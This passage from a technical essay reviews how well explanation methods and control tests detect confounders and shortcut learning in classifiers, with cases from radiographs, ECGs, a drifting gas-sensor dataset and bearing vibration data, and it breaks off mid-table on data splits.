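In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) let a language model run the whole investigation of an image classifier. The model proposes a feature that the classifier may rely on, generates images with and without it, and revises the proposal if the classifier's scores don't fit. They tested this agent on 130 image-recognition systems with planted preferences, then on ten more with two planted preferences each. When a system required both features, the agent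 found both in 80% of cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one that explained the scores.

The agent also did less well when the planted preference was unusual, such as an apron detector that favoured aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's biases limit what it proposes, which is a serious weakness in a search for confounders that nobody expects. This problem affects Bolaños and colleagues' program less because it starts from the moments that influenced the classifier, although its captioning models can still mislabel an unfamiliar sound as a familiar one.

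## Radiographs: do explanations reveal a confounder nobody has mentioned?

The researchers who planted waves, spikes and laughter knew what a good explanation should show, but most engineers who check a finished model don't. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations help these engineers. In its example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee radiographs, and nobody has told the engineer that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The paper also cites a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

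### Networks with a known flaw

They used hand radiographs, which a network sorts into five stages of bone development; knee radiographs with five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a confounder to the training images of one class: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. For the hand radiographs, the confounded class was "pre-puberty".

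To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that did not contain the pattern and that the network assigned to some other class. Then they added the pattern and ran the network again. The spurious score is the share of these images that switch to the confounded class j:

spurious score = P(output with the pattern = j | output without it ≠ j).

If 180 of 200 radiographs switch to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every pattern and class. They trained five networks of each kind from different random starting points.

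These cut-offs exclude networks that combine a shortcut with real evidence, as the press network apparently did. The score also requires a confounder that someone can add to any image, and there is no way to add high speed to the force curve of a slow stroke. *UNMASK* includes a check that doesn't require editing the data. It takes real examples that contain a cue but not its usual label, and tests whether the classifier predicts that label more often for them than for examples without the cue.

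### Three kinds of explanation

For attribution, Adebayo and colleagues used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, SmoothGrad, and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it calculates the gradient backwards through the network.

Concept activation measures how much an output depends on something a person has chosen, such as the tag. The person collects images with and without the tag and records the activity they produce in a hidden layer of the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and its weights, v, give the direction in which activity changes when a tag is present. For any image, the sensitivity of a class to the tag is then

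S = g · v,

where g is the gradient of the class's score with respect to the layer's activity. In a layer of two units with v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (0.5, 1), S is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so slightly more "tag" raises the score. The method they used, TCAV, reports the share of a class's images for which S is positive. Besides the planted patterns, they tested six concepts that radiologists use to judge bone age: three rows of finger joints, the wrist, and the two bones of the forearm.

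Training-point ranking looks for the training images that most affect an output. The influence of training image xᵢ on test image xₜ is

I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This estimates how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted slightly more. A person then looks at the top of the list. If a tagged radiograph brings up mostly other tagged radiographs, the network may be using the tag. The calculation is expensive and often inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a linear model that imitated the network. The outputs of the two had a correlation of 0.87, which is good but means that the ranking explains the imitation.

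### Three measures of similarity

They then compared explanations in three situations:

- **Known signal:** A spurious network explains images that contain the pattern. The measure is the similarity to an ideal explanation that marks only the pattern, so a high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** A spurious and a normal network explain the same images, which do not contain the pattern. A high value is bad, because someone who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
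- **False alarm:** Both networks explain images that contain the pattern. A high value is bad, because the explanation would make a normal network look spurious. A variant compares the normal network's explanation with the ideal one for a spurious network.

For attributions, the measure of similarity was the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand radiographs with the tag:

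| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the image contains the tag, all four methods highlight it fairly well. For the blur, the known-signal values for hands were only 0.13 to 0.21, so attribution failed even for someone who knew about the blur and had blurred images.

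The last row shows that a highlighted tag doesn't prove the network uses it. Maps from normal networks also resembled the ideal map for a spurious network. On the dog photographs, the normal networks' gradient maps were even closer to that ideal (0.76) than the spurious networks' maps were (0.71). The index may be part of the reason, since it rates two maps as similar if both are dark almost everywhere, even when they highlight different things.

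### A low score without a baseline

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that attributions do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. The values in the table don't support this for three of the four methods. By the researchers' own definition, a high value makes an alarm unlikely, but these three methods score 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, fits the conclusion. The researchers also note that false-alarm values are usually higher than cause-for-concern values, and infer that the methods raise false alarms more readily than they give real warnings. This doesn't follow either, because a low cause-for-concern value counts in a method's favour.

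But the low values don't show that attributions work, because the maps of two normal networks may differ just as much. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured this for chest radiographs in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained the same type of network twice on the same data from different random starting points. The similarity between the two networks' SmoothGrad maps was 0.176 for collapsed lungs and 0.270 for pneumonia. For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, it was below 0.5 on both tasks.

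These values come from different images and networks, so they are not an exact baseline for the hands, but they suggest that 0.35 to 0.39 could be ordinary variation. Adebayo and colleagues had five normal networks for each condition and could have compared them with one another without training anything new. The engineer in their example has only one network and no normal one to compare it with, so they couldn't use this kind of difference to find a confounder.

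The other two kinds of explanation gave similar results. Concept activation clearly separated spurious from normal networks when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes directly, but not when they tested the blur. The scores for the six clinical concepts did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network, but a test on so few concepts could miss a real difference.

Training-point ranking worked when the test image contained the pattern, but it could also be falsely reassuring. A common check on such rankings counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, and spurious networks did *better* on it. This makes sense for a tagged pre-puberty hand, because the network treats other tagged images as similar and all the tagged images in the training data are pre-puberty.

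Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that chooses its own concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. The segmentation failed on the stripes and the blur, and it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples. They consider this ineffective, but 25% may be enough to discover the tag. If 100 tagged radiographs yield 25 segments showing the same three letters, someone looking through the groups might well notice them.

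### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Similarity scores can't show what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the classifier's outputs, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers told one group about possible spurious patterns and left the other uninformed. These are the median ratings:

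| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Spurious network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues are a little too harsh in calling all three methods ineffective without prior knowledge. No method led uninformed participants to firmly reject the spurious network, but each affected their ratings. Without explanations, they gave both the spurious and the normal network a 4. With any of the explanations, they gave the spurious network a 3, a statistically significant drop. For training-point ranking, the drop probably reflects general doubt, because the normal network also got a 3. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, however, participants rated the normal network one point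 higher than the spurious one.

Among the informed participants, only those with concept activation rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2. But they gave the normal network a 3, so the difference was again one point. The warning seems to have made them stricter with both networks without helping them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and informed participants without explanations preferred the spurious network, which looks like noise. The participants judged a dog classifier, and a radiologist who sees a map highlighting a hospital tag may react differently.

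A later randomised study of clinicians gives little reason to expect explanations to reveal a confounder nobody has mentioned. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest radiographs, sometimes with help from a deliberately biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that an unbiased model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered accuracy significantly, even with explanations. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the study's first author, Sarah Jabbour, says clinicians have to understand what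 an explanation is communicating.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a confounder

Adebayo and colleagues give advice for people who already suspect a particular pattern. For attribution, they recommend using images that contain the pattern and explaining the score of the class associated with it. For concept activation, they recommend defining the pattern as a concept and testing it against that class. For training-point ranking, they recommend starting from a test image that contains the pattern. These procedures can provide evidence for or against a suspected confounder, but discovering an unknown one requires a method, or a person looking at its results, to identify the pattern in the first place.

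The word "unknown" in the paper's title covers two situations. In the first, the images the engineer inspects don't contain the confounder. The cause-for-concern measure covers only this case, which is realistic for someone who receives a model without its training data. In the second, the confounder is in the images, but nobody is looking for it. A team that trains its own model is usually in this position, because a network can only learn a pattern that is in its training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag on the horse pictures in the second situation, and the marks of speed were in every curve that Kraus and colleagues explained in their rounds on the press.

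The known-signal values apply in the second situation, and they were fairly good for the tag. But a person still has to notice the highlighted tag among many other maps and then question it. People would probably be suspicious of an "MGH" in the corner of a radiograph, but they might not suspect a blurred background, even if the map highlighted it perfectly.

### Can a program read what people miss?

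In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues by asking instead whether explanations contain evidence of a shortcut that people cannot see in them. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that receives an explanation and guesses whether the network that produced it relies on a planted pattern. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's share of correct guesses on explanations from networks it did not encounter in training, so 0.5 means chance.

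The idea comes from information theory. If spurious and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations, no judge can do better than chance. For a perfect judge, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. D is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Real judges fall well short of perfect, which makes the loss hard to interpret, so Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy instead.

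They trained networks to recognise shapes in two sets of computer-generated images, dSprites (two-dimensional) and 3dshapes (three-dimensional). The planted pattern was a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. For each pattern they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks, and used 70 of each to train the judge and 30 to test it. The explanations were Integrated Gradients, influential training examples, and concept extraction, which predicts from a network's internal activity which concepts an image contains.

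| Images and pattern | Integrated Gradients | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

All the scores are above chance. The most surprising are for 3dshapes images that did not contain the pattern and did not belong to the confounded class. The judge was right at least 98% of the time when it used Integrated Gradients maps of these images, although the maps had no obvious sign that a person could use. On dSprites, it was right only 59% to 69% of the time for the same kind of image.

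Cardozo and colleagues also showed why similarity scores need a baseline. They constructed ideal artificial maps, which highlighted the stripe whenever a spurious network would use it, and maps of pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure hardly distinguished the two, with values of 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. The judge scored 0.823 with the ideal maps and 0.512 with the noise.

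This answers the claim that explanations contain no evidence, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The judge was trained on 140 labelled networks, and in each experiment the spurious ones all had the same pattern in the same class. It therefore had more prior information than anyone in the informed group of Adebayo and colleagues' study. Building such a judge for a real confounder would require many networks trained with and without it, and someone who can arrange that already knows what the confounder is. A more relevant test would be to train the judge on the square and the stripe, then try it on the noise. If it still did well, there might be a general sign of shortcuts that a program could detect.

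A score of 1.00 on images without the square should also raise suspicion about the judge. The spurious and normal networks learned from different training images, which may have left other traces in their maps. The judge could be taking a shortcut by using these traces, even if they have little to do with how strongly a network relies on the square. Cardozo and colleagues found that their scores were robust to architecture and training procedure, but that doesn't rule out such a shortcut.

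### Later tests on chest radiographs

The 2022 disagreement is still unsettled. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) includes the failure to detect spurious correlations in its list of critics' arguments to answer. The networks in both experiments are also old, and some were very small.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (*Right for the Wrong Reason*, 2023) tested a wider range of methods on networks that diagnose an enlarged heart. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area in 20% to 100% of the training images with the condition. Their main measure is the share of the confounder's pixels that rank in the top 10% of the image by score. A map that scored pixels at random would get about 0.1.

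SHAP did best among the methods that explain an already trained network. It hides patches of the image in different combinations and gives each patch a share of the resulting change in output. It worked very well for the tag, which fits inside a patch, and less well for the bright lines. Attri-Net, a network designed to base its diagnosis on a readable map, gave the most balanced results. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network was trained on confounded images, which is consistent with its high false-alarm values on the hands.

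Sun, Koch and Baumgartner recommend SHAP and Attri-Net for finding shortcuts, but their evidence is about confirming a known confounder. Their measure requires the confounder's position, and they tested only images where adding or removing the confounder changed the diagnosis. They did not test whether people notice the confounder, which they name as the next step.

### A flat second in a heart recording

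Adebayo and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether their findings would hold for time series. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, using 21,837 ten-second, twelve-lead electrocardiograms. In half of the recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle, they replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value. The network learned this shortcut, and when they planted the flat second in every test recording, the rate of false diagnoses of this condition rose from 0.00 to 0.43. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, probably because the network also had to recognise 22 other conditions.

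They searched for the shortcut in three ways, none of which requires anyone to specify it first:

1. They grouped the recordings by the scores of units inside the network, an extension of Lapuschkin and colleagues' method. The altered recordings formed a clear group, but not an outlying one, because they made up half of the class.
2. They grouped the units by how the network uses them. One outlying group responded to the flat second.
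3. They summarised the network's typical ways of recognising the condition as a few prototypes. One prototype covered half of the test recordings and depended on the same units.

This is better evidence for discovery than the 2022 experiments, and it comes from a time series. But Pahde and colleagues knew what they had planted, and a second of flat signal at the start of a heartbeat recording is easy to recognise once it is on the screen. Someone searching only for outlying recordings would have missed it, because it affected half the class and so did not look unusual.

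Pahde and colleagues' results for chest radiographs also depended on the method. When they brightened some of the images with enlarged hearts, grouping images revealed the change clearly, but grouping units did not. For pacemakers, a natural confounder that is more common in patients with enlarged hearts, both kinds of grouping worked, but the prototypes were unclear. An engineer who doesn't already suspect a particular confounder would have to try all three methods and look through all their output. Outliers can also be medically valid behaviour that the network rarely uses, so Pahde and colleagues leave the final decision to experts.

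Once a person has identified a few affected images, concept activation can help find more, as well as confirm the confounder. Pahde and colleagues used known pacemaker images to find the corresponding direction in the network's activity, then ranked the other images along it. Some of the top-ranked radiographs showed pacemakers that had not been labeled. The method could not have proposed pacemakers as a confounder, because it needed known examples to start, but each new example improves the direction for the next search.

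The captioning program of Bolaños and colleagues and the gradient check in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* also start without a suspected confounder, but they work only for nameable sounds and fixed spikes, respectively. For other signals, another difficulty is that the explanation can depend on the method used. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) shows two attribution methods producing different maps for the same network and the same Ford B recording, and cites earlier work in which no method was best on every measure. Someone who suspects a particular second can check whether both maps mark it, or overwrite that second and run the network again, but someone without a suspicion has to investigate every place where either map looks odd. It is still unclear how well people do this with sensor curves,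 because the later tests did not repeat the comparison of informed and uninformed participants on time series.

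## Gas sensors: identifying a gas before it is released

Researchers exposed a confounder in gas-sensor data by training a classifier on the part of each recording made before any gas entered the wind tunnel. The classifier still identified the gas that was released later. This test did not involve explaining any model's predictions.

### Eighteen thousand recordings in a wind tunnel

The recordings come from an electronic nose, which is an array of gas sensors. Each sensor has a heated metal-oxide film whose electrical resistance changes when a gas reacts with its surface. A single sensor responds to many gases, so a program identifies a smell from the pattern of responses across several sensors.

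Alexander Vergara and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published the dataset in 2013. According to its UCI Machine Learning Repository page, *Gas sensor arrays in open sampling settings* (2013), they recorded 72 sensors on nine boards between December 2010 and April 2012. They used ten gases, including ammonia, methane and toluene, with the boards at six distances from the source, the sensor heaters at five voltages and the fan at three speeds. They repeated each combination 20 times, which gives 18,000 recordings.

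*Dataset from chemical gas sensor array in turbulent wind tunnel* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and colleagues, 2015) describes how each recording was made. The recording starts with 20 seconds of clean air to give a baseline, which is the sensor's reading without gas. Gas then flows for three minutes, followed by one minute of clean air. After the recording stops, the fan flushes the tunnel at full speed for two minutes.

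### Drift

A metal-oxide sensor's reading for the same gas changes gradually and unpredictably over time, which is called drift. *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) lists several causes. The surface of the metal-oxide film reorganises as the sensor ages. Gases from earlier measurements bind to the film and come off slowly or never, which is known as poisoning. Humidity, temperature and air pressure also affect the reading.

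Drift always makes gases harder to identify, but it is a confounder only if it correlates with the label. If the experimenters had picked a gas at random before every recording, each sensor state would have occurred with every gas, and drift would have added noise without creating a shortcut for predicting the gas.

### Dates in the file names

Each file name begins with the date and time of the recording, so 201106060617 means 6:17 a.m. on 6 June 2011. Dennler and colleagues extracted these times and found that the experimenters had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, never alternating gases from one recording to the next. The experimenters had also worked through the distances, wind speeds and heater voltages in sequence.

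The documentation gave readers no reason to expect this. The original paper described repeating the procedure "in a random order" until the team had covered all combinations, which a reader could take to mean that the order of the gases was random too. The 2015 description by Fonollosa and colleagues says more explicitly that, after measuring the baseline, they "randomly selected one of the ten" gases. Fonollosa later co-wrote the 2022 audit that corrected this account.

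A recording and the flushing after it take just over six minutes, so a batch of 300 recordings of one gas at one distance takes about 32 hours. If the experimenters recorded each batch without long breaks, the sensors had little time to change within a batch, but weeks or months to change before a batch of another gas.

### A classifier for clean air

The file names showed that drift could reveal which gas was present. To find out whether it did, Dennler and colleagues used a negative control, a test on data that cannot contain the real signal. They trained a separate linear classifier on each of a set of 0.1-second windows taken at different moments.

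For this test they kept the distance, board, wind speed and voltage fixed, which left about 200 recordings, 20 of each gas. They used seven of the board's eight sensors because the eighth was too noisy. They trained on a random 80% of the recordings, tested on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits.

The classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first 0.1 seconds of each recording, 20 seconds before the release, compared with 10% for guessing. It labeled about 38 of 40 test recordings correctly using readings from seven sensors in clean air. From second 40, when the gas had reached the sensors, the accuracy was 100%.

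This control is especially useful because nobody has to guess what the confounder is. It would have exposed humidity or a faulty cable just as well as drift, provided the problem affected the readings before the release. It also needs no timestamps, so any user of the data could have run it from 2013 onwards. The dataset had more than 100 citations before the audit appeared as a preprint in 2021.

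The control requires only a stretch of recording in which the signal cannot be present, such as the blank periods between stimuli in brain recordings. The metal press's force curve also has such a stretch, because a part cannot tear before deep drawing begins at about point 1,380. If a classifier trained on the points before that in the matched split could still distinguish defective runs from normal ones, it would have to be using something other than the tear, most likely the altered springs.

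A high score on clean air proves that the confounder is in the data, but doesn't show how much a model trained on the gas itself relies on it. A score at chance would not have ruled out confounders, because some only appear with the gas. According to Fonollosa and colleagues, each gas except carbon monoxide had a single concentration at the source, from 100 parts per million for butanol to 10,000 for ammonia. At a fixed distance, a model could therefore identify a gas by the strength of the response instead of its chemical pattern, and no test on clean air would reveal this.

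### Subtracting the starting value

The standard way to correct a drifting baseline is to subtract it. Dennler and colleagues subtracted each sensor's average over the first 0.1 seconds from its whole recording. Every curve then started at zero, so accuracy at the start necessarily fell to chance.

Accuracy was already clearly above chance five seconds into the recording, 15 seconds before the release. It reached about 80% at second 35 and nearly 100% at second 40. Subtraction removes a constant offset, but the readings also changed during the recording, in ways that differed between batches. If a sensor starts at 500 in one batch and falls by 1 every five seconds, but stays at 600 in another batch, subtraction makes the two curves equal only at the first moment.

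Dennler and colleagues suspect that poisoning and slow recovery from earlier exposure both contribute to the changes in clean-air readings. Both long-term and short-term drift were strongest on the boards near the middle of the tunnel, where they expected the most gas to pass. Even gases recorded close together in time, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia, had clearly different baselines, which is hard to explain by slow ageing alone.

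If slow recovery is the cause, the batches make it especially misleading, because consecutive recordings within a batch use the same gas. A classifier could correctly predict toluene before its release by detecting traces that the previous release left on the film. The first recording after each change of gas would help to test this, because a different gas was released just before it. These recordings are few, but they are easy to find from the timestamps.

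Dennler and colleagues then looked for the part of the data that drift had affected least. They kept three gases recorded close together in time: methanol, ethylene and butanol. They also left out the sensor that drifted most and switched to a board with less drift, slightly to the side of the plume. The table compares the results with those for all ten gases:

| Data | First 0.1 seconds | Later, before the release | After the gas arrives | Chance |
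|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gases, raw | 94.3% | Slightly higher | 100% | 10% |
| Ten gases, starting value subtracted | Chance | Clearly above chance from 5 seconds | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| Three gases, raw | About 75% | About 75% | Barely higher | 33% |
| Three gases, starting value subtracted | Chance | Slightly above chance | Just over 60% | 33% |

The raw data for three gases give the strongest evidence of confounding. Classifiers trained on windows after the release could use both the gas and the drift, yet they did hardly better than those that could use only the drift. With ten gases, the scores were so high from the start that they could show little about whether the gas helped.

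Only the last row looks like a proper experiment, with accuracy near chance until the release and higher afterwards. But 60% is a poor estimate of what the sensors can do. The chosen board probably received less gas, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to drift. The subset also has only about 60 recordings at the fixed settings, so the margin of error is at least six percentage points either way. Still, the comparison shows that a score near 100% on the full data is not reliable evidence of how well the sensors identify gases.

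### The studies that had used the data

In the preprint of their audit, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) counted 17 studies that had used the recordings to test gas classification, and urged the researchers behind them to re-evaluate their results. They counted 18 in the published version. None of the 18 described subtracting the baseline or any other measure against drift, though four had normalised the data in a way that removes its absolute scale. At least one reported an accuracy of 100%.

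Dennler and colleagues did not re-run these studies, partly because few teams had shared their code, so nobody knows how much each result was inflated. Several of the 18 studies present general methods for decomposing large tables of numbers and use the gas recordings as an example, so their main conclusions may not depend on the source of the patterns. The conclusions of a study that claims to identify gases are more likely to be affected. Inflated scores can also harm work on other datasets, because a valid score of 70% looks poor next to a published 100%.

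One of the studies, *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (Imam and Cleland, 2019), describes a program modelled on the part of the mammalian brain that first processes smells, and run on an Intel chip that imitates nerve cells. The program learned one sample of each of ten gases and then had to recognise copies corrupted by noise. *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker, 2023) repeated the test with samples from second 15, before the gas was released. The program "recognised" toluene as well as it had with samples from second 90. When Dennler and colleagues trained and tested it on separate recordings of the same gas, it failed to recognise the noisy samples. When they subtracted the baseline as well, it failed even without noise. Imam and Cleland disagreed with the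 verdict on their study.

Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) replied that the criticism of the dataset was correct but "not relevant to our findings". They wrote that they had deliberately set drift aside by taking single samples and studying how well the program could restore them from noise. They also argued that recognition across releases should be expected to fail, because a plume spreads differently each time and sensors scattered across the tunnel therefore receive very different concentrations.

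The reply is a fair defence of the noise removal, because a program can restore a stored pattern whether the pattern came from toluene or from the state of the sensors in June. But the original paper presents the method as one for "identification of odorant samples", and a test that works equally well without the odour is not evidence that the method can identify odours. If two releases of the same gas differ as much as the argument about plumes implies, it is also harder to believe that the near-perfect scores other studies obtained on separate recordings came from the gas. Those studies did, however, use different classifiers and often different sensors.

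### Did practice change?

At least one later study used the data in much the same way. In *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify six of the gases and reject the other four as unknown. They drew training and test recordings at random from those made at the same distance, and gave the networks all 260 seconds, including the 20 before the release. Their best model classified known gases with accuracy that rounds to 100% and detected 99.57% of the unknown ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They rescaled each sensor's readings, but they report no test on clean air and do not cite the audit.

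Chen and colleagues discuss drift at length, but they use the word mainly for the weakening of the signal with distance. They trained and tested separately at each distance, so their results provide little information about changes over time. In these data, an unknown gas also comes from an unfamiliar batch, so a network could reject it only because the sensors were in a state absent from its training data. Testing the network on recordings of a known gas from a new period would show whether it rejects those too.

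People may keep using the dataset partly because there is little to replace it. Dennler, Stark and colleagues (2026) write in *Odour sensing in turbulent plumes with high-speed electronic nose* that a lack of benchmark data holds back work on turbulent plumes, and that the 2013 recordings were the only turbulent wind-tunnel set among earlier datasets. The audit itself recommends those recordings for other purposes, such as estimating the distance to a gas source from fluctuations in the signal, where the identity of the gas hardly matters.

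For new recordings, the audit mainly advises measuring a reference gas at short intervals, to show how far the sensors have drifted, and presenting the gases in random order. If that is impractical, researchers should record several batches of each gas at different times and split the data by batch. The 2013 data are poorly suited to such a split because batches of the same gas tend to be closer together in time than batches of different gases. For example, the toluene files named on the dataset's page are for two different distances and date from 6 and 13 June 2011.

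Some newer experiments follow this advice. *A Neuromorphic Electronic Nose Design* (2024) used a random order of odours and concentrations, with 20 repetitions and a baseline before each release. *High-speed odour sensing using miniaturised electronic nose* (Dennler, Drix and colleagues, 2024) also included blanks, which were puffs of the odourless oil used to dissolve the odours. A blank is a stricter control than clean air because it also includes any effect that releasing a sample has on the sensors.

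Other studies can only reduce the effect of a confounder. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026) measured the smell of infected acorns, taking about 22 closely spaced readings from each jar. They kept neighbouring readings together when they split the data, but could not reconstruct which readings came from which culture. Their classifier may therefore have reached its accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00 partly by recognising the culture. They recorded clean air before each sample, so the baseline test would be easy to add.

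Random order is particularly difficult in a hospital, because researchers can't choose when patients arrive. For *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) collected breath from 1,234 people over 13 weeks, in eight groups of patients and one of healthy volunteers. To check for drift, they trained a model to predict the day of the measurement, from 1 to 71, using only the sensor data. Its median error was two to three days. They describe no separate test data for this check, so the model may have memorised some of the dates, but their other results also point to drift. The AUC was 0.05 to 0.12 lower when they tested on different weeks from those used in training than when they split the patients at random. For lung cancer, it fell from 0.812 to 0.746.

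Splitting by week cannot fix every flaw in the design. Poddiakov and colleagues recorded all the tuberculosis patients in the final two weeks, at a different clinic from the other patients. Only the healthy volunteers measured at that clinic can help separate the effect of the disease from the effects of time and place.

### What an attribution might have shown

Finding the drift did not require a model explanation, and an explanation could easily have missed it. Suppose a sensor reads 500 in clean air during the toluene batch and 600 during the methane batch, and either gas lowers the reading by 20. A model that averages the recording and predicts toluene below 550 would always be right, without using the response to the gas. Its attributions would be spread evenly over the 260-second recording, so roughly 70% of the importance would fall in the 180 seconds when the gas flows, which an engineer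 would probably find reassuring. If the model received only the readings from those 180 seconds, all of the importance would fall there.

Scores for each sensor might have been no more helpful. The sensor that drifted most was a TGS 2602, which its manufacturer sells for detecting air pollutants such as ammonia and organic vapours, so a high score for it would seem chemically plausible.

With a sensible baseline, Integrated Gradients could even hide the drift completely. The starting value of each recording is a natural baseline because it represents the absence of gas, but a constant offset is the same in that baseline as in the recording, so it would score zero. All the credit would go to the changes after the start, even in a model that used only the offset. Running the model on the baseline itself would reveal the problem, because a flat line at 500, with no gas in it, would already produce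 the answer "toluene". This check takes one extra run of the model and amounts to the same test that Dennler and colleagues ran on clean air.

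## Bearings: recognising the part instead of the fault

In the gas-sensor data, each gas had its own batches of recordings, so the state of the sensors could identify the gas. Most public bearing datasets have a similar flaw. Each damaged bearing has one kind of damage and appears in many recordings, so a model that recognises the individual bearing can give the right diagnosis without detecting the damage. Researchers can expose this shortcut by testing the model on bearings it was not trained on, even without knowing what makes a bearing recognisable.

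### Damage and signature

A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn with little friction. Its inner ring sits on the shaft, its outer ring sits in the housing, and balls or rollers run between the two rings, held apart by a cage. Engineers call the tracks on the rings the inner and outer races. To find damage early, they mount a vibration sensor near the bearing.

A ball that rolls over a pit in a race strikes it, and the strikes repeat at a rate that depends on where the pit is. Matania, Bachar and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Processing for the Condition-Based Maintenance of Rotating Machines via Vibration Analysis*, give the rates for the two races:

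outer race: (n · f / 2) · (1 − (d/D) · cos α)

inner race: (n · f / 2) · (1 + (d/D) · cos α)

Here n is the number of balls, f the number of shaft turns per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and α the angle at which the balls touch the races. For nine balls, a ratio d/D of 0.2, an angle of zero and 30 turns per second, a pit in the outer race causes 108 strikes per second and a pit in the inner race causes 162.

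These rates barely show in the ordinary frequency spectrum. *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* explains that each strike makes the bearing, housing and sensor ring at a much higher frequency. Engineers therefore compute the envelope, a curve that follows the strength of the ringing, and look for a peak at 108 or 162 Hz in the envelope's spectrum.

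The ringing depends on everything between the pit and the sensor, so the same damage produces a different signal in a different assembly. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (Matania, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states that taking a test rig apart to change the bearing often alters the vibration in ways unrelated to the fault. It cites an experiment by the bearing manufacturer SKF, *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues, 2021), in which a model had learned how the rig transmits vibration instead of learning about the fault. A model that seems to recognise a bearing may therefore be partly recognising how someone installed it.

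### Splits by segment, by condition and by bearing

A typical recording lasts a few seconds, and researchers cut it into many short segments. They then divide these segments into training and test data in one of three ways:

| Split | What training and test data share | What a model can memorise and still score well |
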